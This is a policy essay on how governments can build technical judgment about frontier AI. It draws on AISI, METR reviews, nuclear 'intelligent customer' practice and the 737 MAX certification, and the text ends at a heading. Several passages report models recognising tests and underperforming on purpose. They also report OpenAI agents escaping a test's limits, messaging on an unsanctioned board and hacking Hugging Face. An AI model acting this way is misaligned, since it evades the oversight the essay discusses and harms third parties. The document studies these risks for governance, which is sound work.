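# How governments can build in-house technical judgment on frontier AI risk

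## What a government has to judge about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems developers build on them. A general-purpose model is software that has learned from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing prose and computer code, answering questions in chemistry or law, and describing photographs. When a developer connects such a model to tools like a web browser or a command line, it can act as an agent, which takes a task from a person and works on it for hours or days, choosing its own steps. The models that count as frontier change from year to year, and people dispute where the boundary lies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the term contested and used it loosely to mean the cutting edge of the technology.

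A few companies, known as labs, build these models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most frontier models, beyond the reach of UK law. Most other countries are in the same position. Chinese labs increasingly publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then download and run such an "open-weight" model, and its maker cannot recall it.

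The lab that makes a model holds most of what an outsider would want to know about its dangers, including the training records, the results of the lab's own safety tests, the logs of how people use the model and the reports of what went wrong. The lab can also run a new model internally for some time before anyone else sees it. In 2023 the UK government wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that no government or other outsider could verify the results. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.) Access has improved since then, and labs now let some government testers examine models before release, but they do so by choice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor disclosure of incidents.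 A government that can't make its own technical assessment has to rely on the lab's, even though the lab has a commercial interest in the result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

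Britain and the United States each run a body that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and, as Professional Security reported, announced its current name in February 2025. AISI is not a regulator, and under its founding paper it would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

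The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISSI is not a regulator either. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its functions as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and serving as industry's main contact in government.

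### Technical judgment

Technical judgment is the ability to say what evidence about a system shows, how sure one can be, and what would change the answer. A minister who hears only that a model "poses low risk" does not know how certain that assessment is or what would change it, and so cannot tell whether to plan for it being wrong or what news should prompt a second look. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says that public bodies must not dismiss harms because the data are incomplete, or claim certainty that nobody has.

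The same test result can have several explanations. If a model fails every task in an evaluation of dangerous chemistry, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Working out which explanation is correct takes people who know how such tests go wrong.

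Policy choice is separate from technical judgment, as events in late November 2026 showed. AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This was a technical judgment, stated with its uncertainty. Burnham then set out four principles of his own: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and a commitment to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the risks. These were policy choices that no measurement could have produced. Another prime minister might have accepted every word of the letter and still preferred to fund more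 safety research, or to wait.

Technical findings are hard to separate from political choices when politicians have not decided how much risk is acceptable. The first gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in Britain's arrangements was that they did not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Without a threshold, a technical body can report how much a model helps an attacker, but not whether that is too much. If its staff say it is too much anyway, they have implicitly set the threshold themselves. The committee wanted the government to decide what risk is acceptable and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions.

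General digital skill in the civil service is the third thing people confuse with technical judgment, probably because the same ministers often answer for both. The UK Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) reports that the department took over AI strategy, the public sector's adoption of AI, and AISI in July 2026. The fact sheet rightly lists these as separate responsibilities. A team that gives an AI assistant to thousands of officials has to understand procurement, data protection and whether the tool saves time. It can do all that well without being able to tell whether a model has concealed a capability from its testers.

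### The questions a state must be able to answer

A government has to judge five things about frontier AI: what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, whether a lab's safety claim follows from its evidence, how fast capabilities are moving, and what an incident means. There are examples of each from the past two years.

One test of what a model can do is Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result shows that the models can find routes of attack that nobody planted, and that this ability grew a great deal within months. It does not show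 that a member of the public could do the same with the released product, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nor does it show that the models could break into a well-defended bank, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. A government would learn more from a rerun with defenders present than from another run without them.

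Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues record, testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. From then on the case for release rested on the safeguards, and a government assessing it had to know how much effort it takes to get past them. In a November 2026 letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI reported "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they will suffice for substantially more capable systems.

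Labs also publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough, and somebody has to check the reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good example because the dispute is narrow. The company's safety policy sets a warning threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

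According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two seemed plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read this version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Someone with only the public report would have concluded that the company had not crossed it, while the fuller evidence suggested that it might have.

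The pace of AI progress matters because governments work to timetables. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes the wide range around that estimate, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that took a year at the old pace would take about nine months at the bottom of that range and four at the top, a large difference for a parliament that needs a year to pass a bill. Pace also determines how long a restriction on one company's model can delay wider access to similar capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier;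 through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. If the finding holds for later models, a government that learns of a dangerous capability in a closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar.

Governments also have to judge incidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what the episode meant for Britain's safety framework, and whether voluntary commitments from the labs were still enough. Three days later the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament his assessment of the whole summer's incidents in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He said that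 all of them had arisen in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice together with comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He added that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards.

Those two statements pull in different directions. If good practice would have stopped the agents, the remedy is to make labs follow it. If organisations that complied with the rules still got hurt, the rules themselves may need to change. Both can be true, since the first concerns how labs contain their agents and the second how everyone else defends against them, but a government needs people who can see that and say how much weight each deserves. (One of the incidents was AISI's own, so the institute was partly assessing itself.)

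### Forms of advice, and four tests of them

Governments took scientific advice long before AI, mostly in three forms. An embedded adviser is a scientist or technical unit that works inside government with regular access to decision-makers. Britain has had a chief scientific adviser since 1964, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) is an embedded unit. An advisory committee is a group of mostly outside experts who answer a government's questions part-time, as the President's Science Advisory Committee did for Eisenhower after the launch of Sputnik. The third form is an emergency group, such as Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis with experts chosen for the event and stands down afterwards. These forms mix in practice. AISI, for example, has its own advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio.

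A government can judge any of these arrangements by four tests. Competence is whether the advisers understand the systems and have seen enough evidence to get the answer right. Independence is whether they would give the same answer if it cost a lab money or embarrassed a minister. Speed is whether they answer while the decision is still open. Influence on decisions is whether the people who decide hear the advice and take it into account. An arrangement fails this last test if the minister never sees the advice, but not if the minister listens and then overrules the advisers for stated reasons.

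An arrangement can do well on one test at the expense of another. METR could estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic only because the company shared extensive non-public data, and in return Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR stated its highest-level conclusions freely and kept the right to disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The access made METR better able to assess the company, but it also left that company in control of how much of the reasoning anyone else could check, including any government that wanted to rely on the assessment.

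## Deciding what to do in-house, share and buy in

A government can form its own view of frontier AI without producing all the evidence itself. It can split the work with other states and pay outsiders for some of it. But if it hands over too much, it can no longer tell whether the evidence it gets back is any good.

### The intelligent customer

The nuclear industry has faced this problem for decades. A site operator contracts out much of its work but stays responsible for the safety of the whole site. British regulators therefore expect it to be an "intelligent customer", a buyer that knows enough to specify expert work and reject a bad answer. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, breaks this role into steps: noticing when outside work is needed, specifying it, setting a suitable standard,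 supervising the contractor, and reviewing the result before accepting it.

When a government hires a company to test whether a new model helps novices with dangerous biology, an official still has to decide who counts as a novice, whether the model's safeguards stay on, how many hours the testers spend on prompting, and what result would be alarming. If the company reports that the model gave little help, the official has to ask how hard the testers tried and whether the model recognised the test. In the Zero Energy test, AISI's own engineers disclosed a setup error that gave models extra access. A government that had bought the same test, with no engineers of its own, would have had to rely on the contractor to notice and disclose the error.

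A government can fairly safely buy in alarming findings about a model, but it needs more skill of its own to accept reassuring ones, because they are much harder to check. A contractor who reports that a model broke into a network can hand over the logs, and a competent engineer can repeat the attack. If the contractor reports that the model could not break in, the government has to trust that the contractor tried hard enough to make it succeed.

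ONR prefers direct employees to hold the core of this expertise. It accepts some "embedded" contractors, who train and work under the operator's arrangements, but the operator has to justify the balance between employees and contractors. According to ONR, decisions about how to use and manage contractors contributed directly to several serious events, including the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. *Intelligent customer capability*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that the capability should match the size of the hazard and that it depends on retaining knowledge as staff come and go. Retaining knowledge matters for AI because a test can go out of date in months, and someone has to remember why last year's version misled people.

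### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The strongest warning comes from aviation. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. Under its Organization Designation Authorization scheme, the FAA gave Boeing authority over parts of the certification of the 737 MAX. Selected Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

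The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both times, MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

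Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities then examined the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those had limited airworthiness experience. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and its engineers also had to approve whatever the FAA had not delegated. The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of roughly 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first but later delegated those too.

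Meanwhile, Boeing changed MCAS. It had designed the software for tight turns at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds, with more power to move the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. Some certification documents were never updated to reflect this. The description of MCAS was spread across several files, and the review team concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from them which signals the system used or how much authority it had. The FAA received the hazard analysis as a summary, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

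The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, gives more examples of information that did not reach the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. Four of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, where federal guidelines assume four, and had found the condition "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

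The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

The two earlier reviews disagree about delegation. The House committee called it excessive and wrote that it had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them expertise they would struggle to hire. No regulator can read everything in a project that takes five years and fills thousands of pages. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, also pointed to the safety record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. That record reflects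 the whole aviation system, so it does not prove that delegation is safe, but it makes it hard to call the practice reckless.

The technical review has the better argument on this point. If the FAA had only delegated less, the papers on MCAS would have gone to two dozen overstretched engineers, some of whom knew little about key parts of the aircraft. The FAA needed more people who could understand the system, and a rule for deciding what they should look at. The reviewers noted that other authorities publish such rules, under which the regulator typically examines an item because it is critical or novel, or because of past experience. They judged that MCAS should have counted as novel, and believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the House committee's evidence shows that rules of this kind aren't enough, because a manufacturer can avoid them by describing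 a new feature as an old one.

In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but kept the practice, when it passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The act has sections on disclosing safety-critical information, oversight staff and limits to delegation. Before it passed, the FAA had to "delegate fully" the functions in a manufacturer's approved procedures manual. Congress struck out those words, according to the copy of the US Code at CustomsMobile. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that the FAA must now approve each delegated employee directly and appoint safety advisers who keep in touch with them throughout a certification. Supervisors who pressure these employees risk civil penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial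 Aircraft Certification* adds that manufacturers may not give them too much work unrelated to certification. In mid-2026 the inspector general still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One of them concerns the rule for adding new technology to old designs, as happened with MCAS.

### Outside assessors for AI

Governments that test AI start from a weaker position than the FAA did. The FAA had legal authority over the aircraft and decades of written standards, while AISI and CAISI depend on access that labs grant voluntarily and on test methods that are only a few years old. No lab employee formally acts for the state. But an official who has only a lab's published safety report is in much the same position as the FAA engineer with the summary of the hazard analysis, because the lab chose what to summarise.

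The aviation rule of keeping critical or novel work in-house needs some adjustment for frontier AI. Most of a new airliner resembles the last one, so little of the work counts as novel. With frontier models, almost everything is new every few months, and a government that tried to keep all of it in-house would again have two dozen people reading everything. Governments therefore have to rely more on severity when deciding what to keep. A small in-house team should concentrate on the few capabilities that could kill many people or disable essential services, and on any claim that a lab can control a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

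Several kinds of outside assessor can do the rest. One kind, the external auditor hired by an AI company, is about to become common in the United States. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In early December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force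 sets deadline for external auditor*.

These auditors may improve safety inside the companies, but they have several weaknesses as a source of technical judgment for the government. The company hires the auditor, and the report goes to the company's board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists no commitment to send the report to a public body, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also write the standards they will be audited against. These minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies will hire their auditors. A private framework for AI safety audits is available, which the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher,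 2026).

Companies pay their financial auditors too, and that system mostly works, but it has public accounting standards and a regulator that inspects the auditors. AI auditing has neither yet. An audit can also confirm that a control exists without showing that it will work. Deutscher recalls that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Hart made a similar point about aircraft in 2019, arguing that as systems grow more complex, complying with every applicable rule does not guarantee safety.

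Federally funded research centers are American research organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work under long-term agreements with a government agency. As assessors, they would answer to the government that funds them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving them this role under an executive order of June 2026. The order sets up classified tests of hacking ability, and participating developers give the government models that cross the threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name research centers as third-party assessors,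 and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the labs whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies concerned, which should limit the extra time and cost. Their independence from the government is less certain. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose who checks one of its own agencies. There is some evidence that such bodies can deliver unwelcome news. MITRE, which runs one of the centers on the federation's list, surveyed the FAA's safety staff after the MAX crashes, and its draft reported that 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. But neither that survey nor a long record in cybersecurity shows that a center can tell when a frontier model is hiding what it can do.

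Independent evaluators such as METR have the most direct experience of frontier models. METR has relied on donations and declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It sees confidential evidence only on terms the lab agrees to, which is why its assessment of Anthropic contains redactions. A government could learn more from the same work if its own agreement with the lab required that a few cleared officials receive the full version, but it would still need officials who could understand it.

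The choice among these assessors depends on the job. A research center is best for classified tests of hacking ability, provided that somebody other than the NSA can read its findings. An evaluator with METR's kind of access is better for a second opinion on a lab's reasoning. The accord's auditors are useful to a government mainly if it can see their reports, which for now depends on the companies' willingness to share them.

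### Pooling between states

Most countries have no frontier lab and will never employ hundreds of AI testers. They can draw on American or British findings, but they need enough expertise and authority of their own to depart from them. Most aviation authorities adopt much of the certification work of the country where an aircraft is built, and China, the European Union and Canada relied on American work when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they were among those that used their own expertise and authority to ground the aircraft before the FAA did.

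In its guidance on smaller licensees, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects them to have a strong intelligent customer capability because they often rely more heavily on suppliers or a parent company. By analogy, a small state can manage with far fewer testers than Britain, but it still needs people who can read a British test report and ask what it left out.

Testing what a model can do in a laboratory is natural work for governments to share, because the results are largely the same in every country. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In a first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,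 Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. As the new name suggests, the network can offer common methods and a place to compare results, but it has no power to obtain models from developers.

Joint testing is easiest on open-weight models, because confidentiality terms or secrecy rules may stop a member with private access to a closed model from sharing what it learned. Countries that want more than shared methods also have to pool authority. The European Union's members have done this with the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under a common law. Smaller states elsewhere could employ a joint team and negotiate access together, which would give them more bargaining power with a lab than any of them has alone.

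Some work is hard for countries to share. A foreign institute can report that a model breaks into a certain kind of network, but it won't know how many hospitals in another country run such networks, and it can't decide how much risk that country should accept. The table below uses these grounds to sort the five questions from the start of this reference into work to do in-house, share or buy in, for a state with at least a small technical team.

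| Question | Where the work should sit | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Mostly shared, with some bought in; in-house for the most dangerous capabilities | Capabilities differ little between countries, and outsiders can build tests and supply labour. The state's own staff should design the most sensitive tests and examine any result that looks reassuring. |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Bought in, with an in-house verdict | Outside attackers bring varied skills, and staff can easily confirm a successful bypass. Deciding how much failed effort counts as proof takes judgment. |
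| Does the lab's safety claim follow from its evidence? | In-house, with a bought second opinion | Accepting or rejecting expert work is the step an intelligent customer cannot hand over. An evaluator with deep access can test the reasoning. |
| How fast are capabilities moving? | Shared | Trends need long series of comparable results on many models. Each state can then apply the shared estimate to its own timetable. |
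| What does an incident mean? | In-house, with partners and contractors on call | The answer depends on national systems and may have to come within hours. The lab, its auditor or a foreign institute may share the blame. |

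## Placing scientific advisers inside government

Where a government places its in-house technical staff largely determines which papers they see, how early they see them, and whom they have to avoid annoying.

Most decisions reach a minister as a short paper in which officials set out a few options and recommend one. By then the officials have already settled what the question is and which answers are realistic. Embedded advisers are useful mainly because they can step in earlier. Suppose officials are drafting a rule that would let a lab release any model that fails a certain test of hacking ability. An adviser in the same building can tell them that models sometimes recognise tests and underperform on purpose, and they can change the draft the same afternoon. An outside committee that reads the finished rule a month later can only object to it. Embedded advisers also hear which decisions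 are coming, so they can start a six-week test before anyone formally asks for the result.

Placing scientific advisers inside government makes them less independent. Advisers who share a building and a boss with the officials they advise find it harder to tell those officials they are wrong, and outsiders find it harder to check whether the advisers did so.

### Three places for an adviser

An adviser who works next to the head of government can get an answer from any department because requests carry that leader's authority. Britain's Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, had considerable early success after 2011. It relied on the Cabinet Office's backing to pressure reluctant departments, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). But such an adviser depends on keeping one politician's confidence and on that politician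 staying in office. Henry de Zoete advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI until July 2024, the month Sunak lost a general election.

An adviser in a department works with the people who write the rules and hold the budget, but also has to work within that department's aims, and the largest decisions may be made at a higher level. The American testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026, sits inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2026 Commerce formally decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with influence over the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

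Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, partly because Commerce's mission is to promote growth. A move might not be enough. AISI is more influential in its own government, according to Transformer, but it also had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff, so placement within government can't explain the whole difference in influence.

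A separate unit has its own head and budget, and can usually speak publicly for itself. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, publishes economic forecasts that regularly embarrass the chancellor of the exchequer. But the rest of government may not tell such a unit what is about to happen, because nothing requires it to. British law therefore gives the budget office a right to the government information it needs. An AI unit would also need a right to information from the labs, which hold most of it.

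### Tizard and Lindemann

The best-known argument about where to place scientists in government concerns two former friends, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann. Tizard, a chemist, ran Imperial College London, and Lindemann was a physics professor at Oxford and a close friend of Winston Churchill.

In early 1935 the Air Ministry set up a small committee under Tizard to look for a defence against bombers. Its members included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill. Within weeks the committee backed a proposal from Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, to detect aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, which became radar. Tizard also persuaded the Royal Air Force to rehearse how controllers on the ground would guide fighters towards a raid, years before the chain of radar stations was complete. When the bombers came in 1940, pilots and controllers already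 knew how to use the information from the stations.

Lindemann joined the committee in the summer of 1935, after Churchill pressed for it, and quarrelled with the other members about priorities. He wanted more work on detecting aircraft by their heat and on hanging mines from parachutes in the bombers' path, and he took his complaints to Churchill. Hill and Blackett resigned in 1936, and the air minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann. When Churchill became prime minister four years later, Lindemann became his personal scientific adviser, with his own statistical staff, and Tizard soon resigned from the Air Ministry.

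On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short minute about bombing German cities. He reckoned that Britain would build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943 and that each would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime, or 400,000 tons in total. Damage in British cities suggested that each ton dropped on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless, so if half the bombs fell on such areas, at least 20 million Germans would lose their homes. The 58 largest German towns had about 22 million inhabitants, a third of the country's population.

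Tizard thought the estimate was about five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. An estimate of this kind multiplies several assumptions together, so moderate optimism in each can produce a large error. If Britain built 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and a quarter of the bombs hit built-up areas instead of half, the estimate would fall by nearly two thirds. The government asked a High Court judge to look into what bombing could achieve, and the campaign went ahead.

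C. P. Snow, a novelist and former physicist who had helped recruit scientists for the war effort, told this story in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and in his book *Science and Government* (1961). He wrote that a survey after the war showed Lindemann's estimate was ten times too high. Snow mainly argued that a lone scientist with power among non-scientists is dangerous, whoever that scientist is, because nobody nearby can check the work. He called this kind of influence "court politics".

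Historians and some of the people involved have found much wrong with Snow's account. Lindemann did not oppose radar, and in 1936 he arranged for Watson-Watt to tell Churchill that work on it was going too slowly. In 1941 he had a civil servant, David Butt, compare bomber crews' claims with photographs. Butt found that of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The Air Ministry had ordered the bombing of city areas in February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's minute, so he was using his arithmetic to defend an existing policy. Tizard doubted that a bomber force of the planned size could be decisive, but he did not reject bombing as such. David Edgerton's *Britain's War Machine* (2011) describes a wartime state full of scientists and engineers, so a dispute between two of them seems a poor guide to how it worked.

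Tizard could be wrong too. The intelligence scientist R. V. Jones, a former student of Lindemann's, recalls in *Most Secret War* (1978) that in June 1940 Tizard doubted the evidence that German bombers were navigating by radio beams. Lindemann brought the matter to Churchill, who called a meeting and let Jones, then 28, explain the evidence himself. An aircraft sent up that night to look for a beam found one.

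The objections weaken Snow's portrait of Lindemann more than his warning about the job. Lindemann's 1942 minute drew on a survey of bomb damage in Hull and Birmingham that the zoologist Solly Zuckerman was helping to run. Lindemann told Churchill that losing a home was especially damaging to morale, but Zuckerman later pointed out that the survey had found no panic in either town. Churchill had Lindemann's summary and no easy way to see how it differed from the findings. On the beams, he heard from the person who had done the work and then ordered a test. Lindemann served him well on the beams and badly on the bombing, so the choice of adviser mattered less than whether Churchill had other sources of information.

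### The chief scientific adviser and the departmental network

Britain now spreads the job across many people. Zuckerman became the first government chief scientific adviser in 1964. The holder of the post advises the prime minister and the cabinet, and stood beside the prime minister at televised briefings during COVID-19. Most departments now also have a chief scientific adviser, often a senior academic who serves for about three years and may keep a part-time university post. The departmental advisers meet as a network under the government's chief adviser. This partly answers Snow's objection, since a minister who doubts one scientist can ask another, and a departmental adviser whom officials ignore can appeal to a colleague with access to the prime minister.

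Parliamentary reviews have found the network's influence uneven. In 2009 a House of Commons committee wanted to move the chief adviser's office from the business department to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, but the government left it where it was. A House of Lords inquiry in 2012 found that the departmental advisers' authority varied greatly. It recommended that departments appoint outsiders with standing in research and give them direct access to ministers and a place on the department's board. The government's own *Science Capability Review* (2019) still found wide differences between departments, so an adviser's title does not guarantee access to important papers.

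A professor who serves in the network part-time, with a small office, can question a claim about a frontier AI model but can't spend weeks trying to break the model's safeguards, which takes a unit with engineers and computers.

### AISI as an embedded unit

AISI began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government". When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair that June, the science and technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a doctorate to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

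The taskforce combined two of the places for an adviser, close to the prime minister and inside a department. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the first director, Oliver Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board. But the taskforce was still subject to Treasury controls and followed the department's ordinary rules on money, appointments and conflicts of interest. The department's ministers answered for it in Parliament.

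When the taskforce became a permanent institute in November 2023, the UK government split the taskforce's work. The institute kept testing and safety research, while the search for new uses of AI in public services stayed with the department's policy staff. The testers therefore did not have to promote what they were testing, although the same ministers oversaw both groups. The government also promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

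AISI has since divided its leadership between people with government experience and people with expertise in AI models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. Its directors have come from government. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott on an interim basis. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice as cementing the focus on national security. De Zoete took over in August 2026, as reported in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had led the institute's creation while he was the prime minister's adviser, and had also spent three years as a special adviser, a political appointment, in the education department, according to Oxford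 Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had been head of safety in the original taskforce.

A director with this background knows how to get a paper in front of a prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote the November 2026 letter to Burnham, and Number 10 published it the next day. The public record contains no clear test of how such a director would handle a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

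### Jade Leung's two jobs

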